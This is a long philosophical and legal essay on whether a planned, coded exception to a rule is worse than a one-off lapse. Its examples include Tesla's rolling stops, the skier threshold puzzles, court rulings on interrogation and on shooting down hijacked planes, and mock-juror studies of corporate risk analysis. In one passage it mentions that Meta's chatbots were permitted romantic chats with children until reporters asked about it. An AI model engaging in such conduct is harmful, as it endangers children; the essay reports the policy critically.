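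Real drivers are less independent than the example assumes. They learn from each other, drink on the same evenings and have their view blocked by the same overgrown hedge. Separate companies can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues, compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If the same is true of driving software, a town whose cars come from five makers may have less protection against a shared mistake than it seems.

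*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its AI model Claude to behave, treats Claude's decisions as "more like policies than individual choices" because so many people send it messages. The document therefore recommends imagining that 1,000 different people have sent the same message. If they all ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed, a few may mean harm, but most are curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should probably answer. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to hurt others. It would let Claude help with other tasks even if most senders had bad intentions, provided they could do little damage or the remaining users would benefit a great deal.

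This is close to weighing expected harm against benefits. It also suggests a better way to think about an exception coded into a car's software. The programmer should consider every junction that the software would register as empty, including the few where the sensors have missed a child, and choose the best response to all of them.

Repetition can also do damage beyond the sum of the small harms, because people lose trust. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid even white lies, partly because Claude is in "an unusually repeated game", where dishonesty that seems harmless in one conversation can destroy people's trust in later ones. Similarly, once pedestrians know that a certain make of car may not stop, they have to wait even for cars of that make that would have stopped.

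### The skiers and the threshold

Some philosophers would object to weighing the harm against the benefit at all. Deontologists hold that certain acts are wrong even when they would produce the best results, and the strictest of them, called absolutists, think that no benefit could ever justify such an act. An absolutist who forbids killing the innocent still needs a rule for cases where somebody might be innocent. Forbidding every act with the slightest chance of killing an innocent person would rule out almost everything, but almost no act is certain to kill one, so the natural compromise is to forbid acts whose probability of doing so is above some threshold.

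Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued that a threshold leads to contradictory advice. In their main example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Nobody can be sure whether he is doing it on purpose. The absolutist they have in mind would allow shooting him if he is, but not if he is innocent and doesn't know what he is about to do.

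Suppose the threshold is 5 per cent, and there is a 4 per cent chance that the skier is innocent. Shooting him is permissible. Now add a second skier on another slope, threatening ten other people, with the same 4 per cent chance of innocence. Shooting him is permissible too. But the chance that at least one of the two is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8 per cent, so shooting both is forbidden. With seventeen skiers, the chance that at least one is innocent would be about 50 per cent. The formula is the same as for rolling stops.

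The threshold violates a principle that Huemer (2010) identified in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*. If each of two acts is acceptable whether or not you do the other, it should be acceptable to do both. Suppose a bomb-disposal officer can make a bomb safe by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but will set it off by cutting both. This doesn't break the principle, because cutting the blue wire is no longer acceptable once she has cut the red. The skiers are different because shooting one has no effect on whether the other is innocent.

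An absolutist could deny this and apply the threshold to the whole series, so that shooting the first skier uses up most of your permitted risk. Huemer thinks this reply might be plausible for two acts but not for a policy. He imagines extremely cautious courts that punish a defendant only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the threshold, which is 1 in 20,000 if the threshold is 5 per cent. After about a thousand convictions, the chance that they had punished an innocent person would still pass 5 per cent, and a million convictions would include about fifty innocent people. On this view, almost no country large enough to need a criminal justice system could permissibly have one.

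It also matters whose acts belong to the series. If it includes everyone's, a jury needs more proof every year because of what other juries have done. If it includes only one's own, Huemer points out, a juror who has already convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence may need much stronger evidence than others on the same jury. Similarly, a sixty-year-old who has always rolled through stop signs would have to stop at them, while a new driver could roll through. A carmaker could take on more risk by splitting into ten companies, each with its own allowance.

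A threshold can also make a duty disappear. Huemer imagines a donor who believes that one artistic masterpiece is worth more than any amount of ordinary relief for the poor. Two artists each need $10,000, and each has slightly less than the threshold chance of producing a masterpiece. Each gift would be a mistake on its own, but together they pass the threshold and become the best use of the money. Similarly, a manager may reject a hundred cheap safety fixes one at a time, because each has only a tiny chance of saving a life, even though he would have approved them as a package.

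In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch defend the threshold by arguing that moral constraints come from the status of individual people. Each skier has a claim against being shot on weak evidence, and 96 per cent certainty satisfies that claim. The two skiers do not form a further person who could complain about the 7.8 per cent risk across both shots, so if each shot is permissible, the pair is too. This fits how people think about trials, where a defendant is entitled to proof beyond reasonable doubt in his own case but is not owed stronger proof because many other people have been convicted.

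This is a good answer to the skier case, but it is hard to limit to cases like that one. Huemer considers a version of the individualist view that forbids imposing more than a 10 per cent risk of a rights violation on any one person. He then imagines a soldier in a just war who has several ways to end the fighting, each of which would save many more lives than it took. One is to shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian. Another is to have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people. Shooting the brother exceeds the 10 per cent limit, but launching the missile doesn't, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10 per cent risk. Under this view, a soldier with just these two options would have to launch the missile.

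The example is grotesque, but a fleet of cars also spreads a very small risk over an enormous number of people. The risk to each person would stay below any reasonable threshold, even if the maker's cars killed thousands of people a year. Individualists need another way to take account of numbers, at least for risks below the threshold.

A designer might deny that this concerns him, since shooting a skier is deliberate killing and nobody at a car company wants a pedestrian to die. Many absolutists accept the doctrine of double effect, which forbids intentionally harming innocent people but sometimes allows an act that will harm them as a side effect. Huemer rejects the doctrine as a general solution because a person can intend to harm someone without being sure that he is innocent, as in the skier case. The designer can still use the doctrine to avoid an absolute ban, but he needs a reason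 for causing a foreseen death, and saving a few seconds is a weak one.

Huemer's own solution is to give up the idea that some wrongs have infinite weight. If the certainty of violating a right counts against an act with weight W, a probability p of violating it counts with weight p × W. W can be very large, so this does not require anyone to treat rights as unimportant.

Lazar argues in *Duty and Doubt* that the central ideas of decision theory should not put deontologists off, even though multiplying harms by probabilities looks like their opponents' reasoning.

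On Huemer's approach, repetition can't turn a good trade into a bad one, as long as harms and benefits grow in proportion, but it can make a bad trade easier to see. Suppose a rolling stop saves the people in the car three seconds, and a person killed by one loses forty years of life. If the risk of killing someone is 1 in 100 million, each stop takes an average of nearly thirteen seconds of life from other people. Comparing time at a junction with years of life is crude, but on these figures even a single stop is a bad trade. Thirteen seconds is easy to overlook, but a billion stops would save 95 years of waiting and take 400 years of life.

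In *Anton's Game*, Seth Lazar (2016) doubts that expected values are enough to guide a decision that someone faces repeatedly. He asks whether tiny probabilities deserve their full weight, whether there are reasons against imposing a risk apart from the harm it may cause, and whether the harm someone has already done should affect what they do next.

A puzzle in Lazar's *Ethics and Expectations* illustrates the last of these. A runaway trolley will kill whoever is at the end of its track unless you pull a lever. The lever sends it either onto a track where it stops or onto a loop, where it kills whoever is there and returns to the lever. A villain sets the odds. Suppose, for example, that the chance of the loop is 80 per cent, five people are at the end of the main track, nobody is on the stopping track, and one new person is on the loop each time.

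Pulling the lever every time will kill four people on average, so it is better than letting the trolley kill five. But there is a 26 per cent chance that it will kill six or more. After six deaths, the odds are the same as at the start, because continuing to pull will kill four more people on average and stopping will let the trolley kill five for certain. A limit on the total harm one person may cause would require you to stop, but stopping would probably make things worse.

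A carmaker whose software feature has already killed someone should be cautious about applying this reasoning. The odds in the puzzle are known, so deaths don't change the estimate of the risk, but each death caused by new software is evidence that the maker has underestimated it.

### What could each person reject?

Contractualists offer a different way of protecting individuals. T. M. Scanlon, who developed the best-known version in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by someone. To test a principle, you compare the strongest complaint any one person has against it with the strongest complaint any one person has against the alternatives. You don't add complaints together, so a million small inconveniences can't outweigh one person's death.

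When an act imposes a risk, it is unclear what a person's complaint against it depends on. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), defends the ex ante view, which says that the complaint depends on the person's prospects when the decision is made. He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. About a thousand children would die, but nobody can know in advance which ones. Frick thinks the second vaccine is permissible because it gives every child better prospects, so a parent thinking only of her own daughter could reasonably choose it.

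On the ex post view, the strength of a person's complaint depends on what actually happens to them. We know that some children will die if they get the second vaccine, and a dead child has a far stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Supporters of this view add that not knowing who will die is only a fact about us. Suppose a blood test could identify the thousand children in advance, and the factory can make only one of the vaccines. According to the ex ante view, officials may choose the second vaccine only if they don't run the test, even though the vaccine would kill the same children in both cases.

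Frick can answer that every parent would have had reason to leave the test in its box too. Air travel also raises a problem for the ex post view. Aircraft occasionally crash and kill people on the ground, and a dead bystander's complaint is stronger than any passenger's complaint about having to go by train. If only the strongest individual complaints count, air travel seems to be wrong.

The ex ante view must also deal with schemes that choose their victims at random. If a lottery chose a few children for lethal medical experiments that benefited all the others, every child might have better prospects with the lottery than without it. Frick answers that each stage of a scheme must be justifiable to each person as things stand at that stage. When the experiment starts, the doctor can't justify it to the particular child in front of her. This answer helps with Huemer's missile only if a person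 has to act after the computer has chosen the city. If the soldier programs the computer to choose and launch, there is no later human decision to test, and the same is true of a coded exception.

The ex ante view also does not distinguish independent errors from shared ones. Suppose a third vaccine has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing for all million children together and otherwise works perfectly. Each child's prospects are the same as with the second vaccine, so no child has a stronger complaint. Yet the second vaccine would result in about a thousand deaths, while the third carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a million. Anyone who thinks it matters which we choose must be considering something besides each child's prospects.

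The ex ante view is surprisingly permissive toward the designer of a rolling stop. If a billion rolling stops a year cause ten deaths among the roughly 340 million people in the United States, the average person loses about 37 seconds of expected life a year. Even a child who faces fifty times the average risk loses only about half an hour. About 274,000 cars doing ten rolling stops a day would account for the billion, and each owner would save three hours a year. If complaints are compared one by one, an owner's complaint about losing those three hours is the strongest, although the public as a whole loses four times as much as the owners gain. That seems a serious weakness in the view, at least where the people who take the risk are not the ones who bear it.

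On the ex post view, the answer for the designer is the opposite, because ten people will almost certainly die and nobody's complaint about lost time comes close to theirs. Contractualists judge principles that everyone may act on, so a driver can't justify his rolling stops just by saying that they will probably never hurt anyone. A principle that lets him roll through an empty junction also lets millions of others do it, including those who are bad at telling whether a junction is empty. On either view, the answer for the driver is largely the same as the answer for the designer.

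Barbara Fried, a law professor at Stanford, traces the problem to the contrast between risk and harm. In *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* (2012) and related essays, she argues that philosophers who refuse to trade one person's life against other people's benefits usually allow ordinary risky conduct, such as driving, while forbidding conduct that is certain to kill. But the two are often the same conduct described at different scales. A single drive carries a risk of death, but a nation's driving over a year is certain to kill thousands. The verdict then depends on which description is chosen, when the moral theory should settle it. Fried concludes that anyone who wants to regulate risk has to weigh total costs against total benefits in some way.

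So "he only took a risk" and "they knew people would die" can't by themselves explain why one is worse. The driver and the designer should both have to show that the time saved was worth the danger. Fried's argument is strong against anyone who picks whichever scale suits his conclusion. It is less successful in showing that the choice of scale is arbitrary, because people make decisions of different sizes. When a commuter rolls through a junction on impulse, his decision covers one stop. When a programmer releases the function, the decision covers a billion. The driver who decided years ago that empty junctions don't need a full stop made a decision that covers 182,500. He has less excuse than the commuter for thinking only about the junction in front of him, though his total is still thousands of times smaller than the programmer's.

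## Why might a violation be excused afterwards but not authorised in advance?

People object when a company programs its cars to roll through stop signs, partly because that one decision can cover a billion stops. They also object because a company that decides when its cars will obey the sign has begun to rewrite the rule, which nobody gave it the power to do, whereas a driver who rolls through a stop sign breaks the rule but leaves it unchanged. If rewriting the rule is a separate wrong, it could explain why a judge might forgive someone for breaking a rule in an emergency but refuse to let anyone plan the same breach. Judges in Israel and Germany have taken roughly this position on far more serious acts.

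### The interrogator and the airliner

In the 1990s Israel's internal security agency, the General Security Service, used force on some suspects under written directives. Interrogators shook suspects so hard that their heads swung back and forth, and one man died after being shaken. They also tied suspects to low, tilted chairs, with sacks over their heads and loud music playing. Like Tesla's rolling stop, the practice came with conditions. Before shaking anyone, an interrogator had to consider how serious and urgent the danger was, look for another way to prevent it, check the suspect's health and get permission from senior officers. A committee of ministers had approved the rules.

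The state justified the directives by citing the defence of necessity. Under Israel's penal law, a person isn't criminally liable for an act that is immediately necessary to save someone from serious harm, if there is no alternative. The state argued that an interrogator commits no crime if he shakes a suspect who knows where a bomb is and won't say, and that his superiors may therefore tell him in advance when he can do it.

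In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999), Israel's Supreme Court rejected that last step. The nine judges were willing to assume that an interrogator could plead necessity if prosecutors charged him, even if the bomb was not due to explode for days or weeks. But they described necessity as "an improvised reaction to an unpredictable event", and held that it could not support general directives. A decision not to punish one person for what he did in one situation doesn't give an agency the power to hurt people. They said the rule of law requires that power to come from a statute.

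The judges took no view on whether parliament should pass a law authorising acts that interrogators would otherwise have to defend as necessary. If it did, and the law met Israel's constitutional limits, an interrogator would no longer need to plead necessity. The court therefore objected to who had made the rules. It quotes the legal scholars Kremnitzer and Segev, who explain that the necessity defence exists because nobody can write accurate rules for emergencies that vary and take people by surprise. They add that when the circumstances are known and may recur, there is no reason not to set out the rules beforehand.

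German judges went further and ruled that even parliament lacked this power. In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small plane, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed once he got what he asked for. Partly in response, a 2005 law allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a plane that someone was about to use to kill people, if nothing else would stop it. Six frequent flyers challenged the law.

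Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, declared the power to shoot down hijacked planes void on two grounds. The constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons in disaster relief. The power was also incompatible with human dignity, which the constitution calls inviolable and which generally forbids the state to turn a person into a "mere object". Passengers on a hijacked plane can't escape the hijackers or a missile, and the judges reasoned that a state that shot them down would be using their deaths to save others.

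The court rejected the argument that the passengers were going to die anyway, holding that a life has the same protection however little of it remains. It also doubted that anyone on the ground could be sure. A pilots' association had told it that interceptors can't get close enough to see much, so the hijackers' intentions would usually remain uncertain until the end. The court called the idea that passengers consent by boarding "an entirely preposterous fiction". It held that shooting down a plane carrying only attackers would not violate their dignity, because they had created the danger and could end it by turning away.

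The judgment leaves open how the criminal law should treat someone who gave the order anyway. Parliament could not justify the killing in advance, but a criminal court might still excuse the minister or pilot afterwards. That excuse would cover only one person's decision in one case, whereas a statute would have justified every future shoot-down that met its conditions.

The dignity argument alone doesn't explain this difference, because a pilot who kills the passengers treats them as a means whether or not a statute allows it. With a statute, the state also announces that it may lawfully kill its own innocent citizens. The state can also do this without a statute. In 2007 the defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, said he would order a shoot-down if there were no other way to protect people, relying on an unwritten emergency exception. He was claiming an excuse in advance, and if his pilots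 had believed him, the result would have been much the same policy that the court had struck down.

### From pilots to programmers

Germany's transport minister appointed a commission to write ethical rules for self-driving cars. The eighth of its twenty rules concerns choices between one human life and another (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017). The commission wrote that a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several acts unlawfully, but "would not necessarily be acting culpably". A court can reach that judgement only in retrospect, after looking at the particular circumstances. The commission concluded that programmers can't readily turn such judgements into general rules made in advance.

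It gave the example of a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead. A human driver could choose to go over the cliff or risk killing the children. If a programmer had already chosen the cliff, the choice might be morally correct, but someone other than the driver would have decided that the driver should die.

Software's behaviour has to be set in advance. A car with no instruction for the hillside will still do something, probably brake in its lane, and its engineers know this. Even if they don't write a rule that selects a victim, they are still deciding how the car will behave. The commission accepted this for less tragic choices. Under its seventh rule, cars must be programmed to damage property or harm animals if that prevents injury to people. In its explanation, the commission acknowledged that damage to property could mean an oil spill or the collapse of a city's power grid.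 It kept the rule because it was technically feasible and offered the greatest reduction in accidents in most cases, which is a common argument for adopting a policy that will sometimes be wrong.

The commission also thought that programming a car to minimise the number of people hurt could be justifiable, if it reduced the risk to every road user equally. It used vaccination as an illustration, and its reasoning is close to the ex ante view that Frick defends. When the car is programmed, nobody knows who the victims will be, and the commission contrasted this with the hijacked airliner, whose victims are already identifiable.

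When parliament passed the aviation law, nobody could have named the passengers, just as nobody can name a car's possible victims when it is programmed. But a minister would have had to make a second decision, about particular people, while a car follows its program. It would be strange if removing that last human decision made a killing easier to justify. The commission seems to have been uneasy about this too, because it refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It reached no consensus on cases where all the possible victims are already in danger.

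### Who may make an exception?

*Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), by the philosopher John Rawls, gives the best-known account of why a general permission needs a different defence from a single act. Rawls was answering an objection to utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever has the best consequences. Critics said a utilitarian would have to approve of hanging an innocent man if everyone thought him guilty and his death would stop a wave of cruel crimes. Rawls asked who was supposed to make this decision, and by what authority.

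John Rawls invented an institution called "telishment" to show why the question matters. Under telishment, senior judges, the police chief, the justice minister and a committee of legislators may together arrange the conviction of an innocent person during a crime wave if they think it would serve society. Nobody could effectively check these officials, since the system depends on deception. People would wonder whether each convict was guilty and whether they themselves might be next. Because of these problems, an office empowered to order such hangings no longer looks useful, even if a single hanging can when considered alone.

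Similarly, someone who breaks a promise may plead that keeping it would have had extremely severe consequences. He can't just say that breaking it seemed best on the whole, because the point of promising is to give up the freedom to decide that way. In baseball, a batter may believe that the game would be better with four strikes, but he can't ask for a fourth when he has used up three. To argue for the change, he has to act as a reformer rather than a player, and he then needs some right to reform the rules.

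Rawls adds that an exception to such a rule is a further specification of it. On this view, anyone who writes a standing exception is legislating. A driver who runs a stop sign because he is late breaks the rules of the road without proposing new ones. Tesla, which is not a road authority, in effect amended the rule for all-way stops when it set its seven conditions.

Rawls distinguished rules like this from rules of thumb, which summarise what usually works and which anyone may set aside when they don't fit. A stop sign is partly both. When several cars arrive at an all-way stop, the rule settles who goes first, and it works only if drivers don't make their own exceptions. At an empty junction there is nobody to coordinate with, so stopping looks more like a precaution that a sensible person could skip. But the sign also means that drivers don't get to decide whether the junction is empty.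 The authorities could have left that decision to them by putting up a yield sign.

*rawls and rules* (2010), a post on a Kant blog, argues that this account of practices fits Immanuel Kant's ethics better than the rule-of-thumb account does. In his *Groundwork* of 1785, Kant told people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. A man who borrows money on a false promise can't will everyone to do the same, because then nobody would lend. Kant observed that wrongdoers usually want the law to stand, with an exception for themselves or just for this once, and don't want their own principle to become a universal law.

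That describes many lapses better than it describes a coded exception. The hurried driver wants everyone else to stop. But stop signs would still be useful if everyone rolled slowly through junctions that really were empty, so Tesla's rule arguably passes a test that the hurried driver fails. A Kantian who objected to the rule would have to show that cars, or people, can't be trusted to tell when a junction is empty.

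Kant proposed a test of publicity in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). An action that affects other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it could succeed only by staying secret. Meta's policy of letting its chatbots have romantic chats with children did badly on this test, since the company removed it when reporters asked about it. Tesla's rolling-stop feature did better because it appeared in a settings menu, though pedestrians wouldn't have seen it there. Kant warned that passing the test proves little, because someone with enough power doesn't need to hide his actions.

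### Leniency that works only if nobody plans on it

The publicity test also seems to rule out a common practice in legal systems. In *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984), the law professor Meir Dan-Cohen distinguishes conduct rules, which are rules for how the public should behave, from decision rules, which are rules for how officials should treat people who misbehave. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, "Let no man steal" is a conduct rule for everybody, while an instruction to judges to hang convicted thieves is a decision rule.

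Dan-Cohen then imagines that the public and the officials live in separate soundproof rooms, so each group hears only its own rules. He uses the rooms to examine duress, the defence available to someone who commits a crime under threat. Stephen, the Victorian judge, had objected to the defence because he thought the law should forbid a crime most clearly when the temptation to commit it is strongest. Others thought it unfair to punish people for giving in to pressure that their judges might not have resisted either. With soundproof rooms, a lawmaker could satisfy both sides by telling the public never to commit the crime and telling judges to spare anyone who committed it under duress.

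People can learn what the courts will excuse and change their behaviour accordingly. If the law announced exactly how severe a threat excuses helping with a robbery, gangs would know how hard to threaten their recruits, and the recruits would know when they could stop resisting. The announcement could therefore lead to more robberies, even if every acquittal was fair. This is a practical reason to excuse a breach afterwards without authorising it in advance. Robinson's *Rules of Conduct and Principles of Adjudication* makes a similar distinction between rules that direct people in advance and principles for assessing their blame afterwards.

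Courts can sometimes excuse people without the public learning that they do so. Legal Theory Lexicon (2003), an online guide for law students, describes how judges might boldly declare that ignorance of the law is no excuse while excusing ignorant defendants on technical grounds that few laypeople would understand. Dan-Cohen did not endorse such arrangements, and wrote that identifying them might serve as a warning. He also recognised that people might guess the hidden rule from the pattern of decisions.

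Companies are especially good at guessing which violations officials will excuse, because they employ lawyers who know both sets of rules and can collect data on enforcement. A carmaker might program its cars to drive just within the margin over the speed limit that police usually ignore, using guidance meant for officers to decide how fast its cars go. Leniency that was harmless while people couldn't count on it then becomes, in effect, a new speed limit. But this argument is uncomfortable because it defends a system in which the law is stricter in print than in practice. Well-informed people know this, so a cynical driver gets more from the system than a careful one who believes the sign.

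### The case for doing it openly

Alan Dershowitz, a Harvard law professor, thought the hypocrisy was the greater danger. In *The Torture Warrant* (2004), he defended requiring a judge's written permission for torture. He said he opposed torture but was convinced that officials would use it if they ever held a suspect who could reveal where a bomb was. If so, the choice is between torture in secret and torture under a warrant.

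A torture warrant would require officials to present their evidence to somebody outside the investigation before anyone was hurt. It would leave a record and put the responsibility on senior people who could otherwise deny knowing anything. Without a warrant, a junior interrogator has to guess what his superiors want and may go to prison if he guesses wrong. Dershowitz expected warrants to reduce torture. His argument also counts against any organisation that keeps a strict written rule for the public but lets its staff understand that they should ignore it, as a foreman does when he lets workers go without safety harnesses.

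Critics reply that permission meant for rare cases comes to be used in ordinary ones. The Israeli directives give them some support. The state justified force by the rare case of the ticking bomb, yet interrogators kept suspects who were merely waiting for questioning in painful positions for long periods. Dershowitz could answer that the agency was approving its own methods without a judge. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron made a deeper objection, that legal torture would corrupt law itself. But as *Heaven*, a UCLA Law Review essay, points out, this argument about law leaves open whether an official who was willing to sacrifice the law could sometimes be right to torture.

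Oren Gross, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues in *Are Torture Warrants Warranted?* (2004) for keeping the ban on torture absolute while recognising that, in a catastrophe, an official may go outside the law. Society then decides how to respond. According to a law blog's summary, *Oren Gross on Torture* (2004), it could publicly pardon the official or even praise him. Gross prefers this to a judge's approval in advance. A warrant removes the official's personal risk, but an official who can't be sure of a pardon has a strong reason to act only when he is convinced that the disaster is real.

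In 2002 Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy head of police in Frankfurt, Germany, was trying to find a kidnapped eleven-year-old boy. He ordered an officer to threaten the suspect with severe pain and recorded the order in the police file. The suspect talked, but he had already killed the boy. A court convicted Daschner but gave him only a warning and a suspended fine of €10,800. It upheld the ban on such threats while showing mercy to a man who had admitted what he did. In 2010, however, the European Court of Human Rights found the punishment too light to deter other officers.

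The European judges had identified the weak point in Gross's proposal. A single pardon is an act of mercy, but after several pardons the next official can expect one too. In its 1999 judgment, the Supreme Court of Israel had said that the Attorney General could write guidelines on when interrogators who claimed necessity would not stand trial. The Supreme Court of Israel (2018) later dismissed a petition to cancel the Attorney General's written framework, brought by a man who said interrogators had tortured him. By then the group that had brought the 1999 case had counted more than a thousand complaints since 2001 and no prosecutions. If interrogators can read the framework and see that nobody stands trial, forgiveness afterwards is much like permission beforehand, but without the judge or the public record that Dershowitz wanted.

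Gross's approach therefore seems better for events that are rare and hard to foresee, while Dershowitz has the stronger case when the breach will recur. This means that an organisation can't routinely ask for forgiveness and still claim to have no policy. It doesn't make torture warrants a good idea, since some recurring breaches should simply stop.

### Stop signs, ambulances and cyclists

Much of this argument does not carry over to traffic rules. A car that creeps through an empty junction doesn't treat anyone as a mere object, and empty junctions are among the most predictable situations on the road. By Kremnitzer and Segev's reasoning, that predictability is a reason to settle the rule in advance. Legislatures often do this. American traffic laws let ambulances pass red lights with care and generally let ordinary drivers turn right on red after stopping. Many let a driver cross the centre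 line to get around an obstruction, which would cover Lin's fallen branch. Since 1982 Idaho has let cyclists treat stop signs as yield signs, which is almost the same exception as Tesla's but for a much lighter vehicle.

So a standing exception is not wrong in itself, even an exception to stopping at stop signs, but as in the graver cases, there is still the question of who may write it. The defence of necessity would not help a carmaker here. The encyclopedia article *Justification* explains that courts generally refuse to hear that defence when lawmakers can be said to have anticipated the claim and rejected it. Lawmakers who require a full stop at one sign and only a yield at another have surely considered empty junctions.

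Who wrote a rule matters even when its content is the same. Idaho's legislators had to vote in public, and pedestrians could object, whereas Tesla's rule was a product feature that only its customers could switch on or off, and the pedestrians who bore part of the risk had no say. Still, a road authority's decision may deserve little deference if it put up the sign years ago to quiet a complaint and never studied the traffic. Overruling the authority is a small overreach that can't by itself make a rolling stop a serious wrong, but it matters more when the rule protects people from greater dangers.

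A planner, unlike a person in an emergency, can also ask for permission first. A father driving a choking child to hospital has no time to seek a change in the law, but a company that runs a function in test cars for fifteen months does. If lawmakers refuse, the company can't go ahead and pretend that nobody had considered the matter. Persuading fifty states would be slow, and if an exception made the roads safer, people would be hurt while the company waited. In that case, it could follow Gross's official by breaking the rule openly and accepting the consequences. Tesla disclosed the rolling stop but left the driver to face the ticket.

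## Do people judge deliberate trade-offs more harshly, and are they mistaken?

Courts and philosophers give reasons for treating a planned violation as worse than a lapse, but jurors don't have to explain their verdicts. When jurors punish a company that weighed safety against cost, they may be condemning the danger it left in its product, or they may be appalled that it put a price on a life. These motives are hard to tell apart in a trial, but an experimenter can test them separately by changing one fact about the company and keeping the accident the same.

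### Mock jurors and a $400 design change

In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi described an experiment with almost 500 Americans eligible for jury service. Each read one version of a story about a carmaker that did not redesign an electrical system, though doing so would have prevented ten expected deaths. The redesign would have cost $400 a car, or $40 million in total, which is $4 million for each life saved. A court had since awarded $800,000 in compensation for a death. The participants read standard jury instructions on punitive damages, then said whether they would award any and how much.

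Some participants read that the company had done no analysis. Others read that it had compared the cost of the change with the value of the lives at stake, valuing each life at either $800,000, the sum the court had awarded, or $3 million, the figure NHTSA then used to decide whether a safety rule was worth its cost. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) reports the results together with those of a follow-up study with 206 participants.

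| What the company did | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis at $800,000 a life | about the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis at $3 million a life | no lower | $10 million |
| Sequel: had an analysis but ignored it | 89% | $3 million |
| Sequel: explained how such analyses had improved its cars | 76% | $1 million |

Figures like NHTSA's come from what people accept in return for small risks. If workers earn an extra $910 a year for a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, then 10,000 of them together receive $9.1 million for the one death expected among them. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life.

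The change cost $4 million per life saved, so it failed both analyses. The company that valued a life at $3 million had followed the government's method, but the median award against it was ten times the award against the company that had done no analysis.

Most people wanted to punish the company whether or not it had done the analysis, so the analysis mainly affected the amount. In another version with no analysis, the safety change would have cost only $1 million per life saved. The share favouring punitive damages rose to 92 per cent, but the median award stayed at $1 million. Participants don't seem to have paid much attention to the cost of the change.

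The two companies differed in what they believed about the risk, as well as in whether they did an analysis. The company that did no analysis believed that any risk was insignificant, and its car had one of the best safety records in its class. A company that has multiplied ten deaths by $3 million can't believe that. Participants may therefore have been punishing knowledge of the risk, as jurors are supposed to do under the conscious-disregard standard in *Grimshaw*. Real jurors have objected both to what a company knew and to its treating people as numbers. After a trial over fires in General Motors trucks, jurors repeatedly said that "they knew". After the *Anderson* verdict over the Malibu, one juror told reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them."

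In the sequel, by Viscusi (2002), the median award was $3 million against a company that said it had never used its engineer's analysis. The median was only $1 million against another company that also knew about the danger, but explained that similar analyses had led it to reinforce its doors and add stability controls, and that it had chosen other changes that might save more lives at less cost. People seem to have minded the calculation less when they could see what it was for.

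In every version of the experiment, the company made one decision that set the design of about 100,000 cars. The experiment therefore compares different ways of arriving at a policy, and it provides only indirect evidence about whether people judge a policy more harshly than a lapse.

Oddly, valuing lives more highly made the punishment larger. Viscusi suspects that the $3 million served as an anchor, a number that people start from and adjust. Jurors who wanted the company to take safety more seriously may have felt that the penalty had to exceed the company's figure. If so, the jump from $3.5 million to $10 million reflects how people pick a number more than how much they blame the company.

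A real trial might weaken this effect, because the defence can offer a lower number. Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, cites research in which such counter-figures moderated awards. He was criticising a wider programme of jury experiments by Viscusi and others, which Exxon had largely funded while it was fighting a punitive award of about $5 billion over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. In another of the programme's experiments, Vidmar counted thirty sentences for the plaintiff and three for the defendant. Readers of such a case may favour punishment because they have read little of the defence's side. This imbalance weakens any claim about how often real juries punish, but it matters less for a comparison between versions of the same story.

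In *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, the law professor Neal Feigenson (2003) reviewed the same research and concluded that the discrepancies it reported were real. He listed the harsher treatment of companies that had done a competent analysis among the research's striking findings, but he disagreed with the researchers over whether that treatment was a mistake.

### Agonising over money

Psychologists call the kind of exchange that upset the mock jurors a taboo trade-off. It sets something people hold sacred, such as a life, against money. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) found that people responded to such trades with moral outrage and with "cleansing", an urge to reaffirm the value being traded.

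In one of their experiments, a hospital administrator had to decide whether to spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. In another version, he had to choose between two sick children. People thought better of him if he agonised for a long time over the choice between the children, but worse of him if he took a long time to choose between the boy and the money, even if he saved the boy in the end.

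The administrator was deciding about one patient and broke no rule, so this evidence is also indirect. But it suggests why a careful record can hurt a company. If a company holds months of meetings about whether to save lives or $40 million, it seems to have seriously considered something a decent person would have dismissed. This may also explain why the last company in Viscusi's sequel did better. It mentioned other changes that might save more lives, so it was no longer just weighing lives against money. The hospital could have made a similar argument, since better equipment also saves patients.

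Stephen, the Victorian judge, thought that killing on a whim could be worse than planned murder. *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character* (Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro, 2012) reports two experiments with a similar result. People judged someone more harshly for making an immoral decision quickly than for making it slowly, and they gave more credit for a quick decision to do the right thing.

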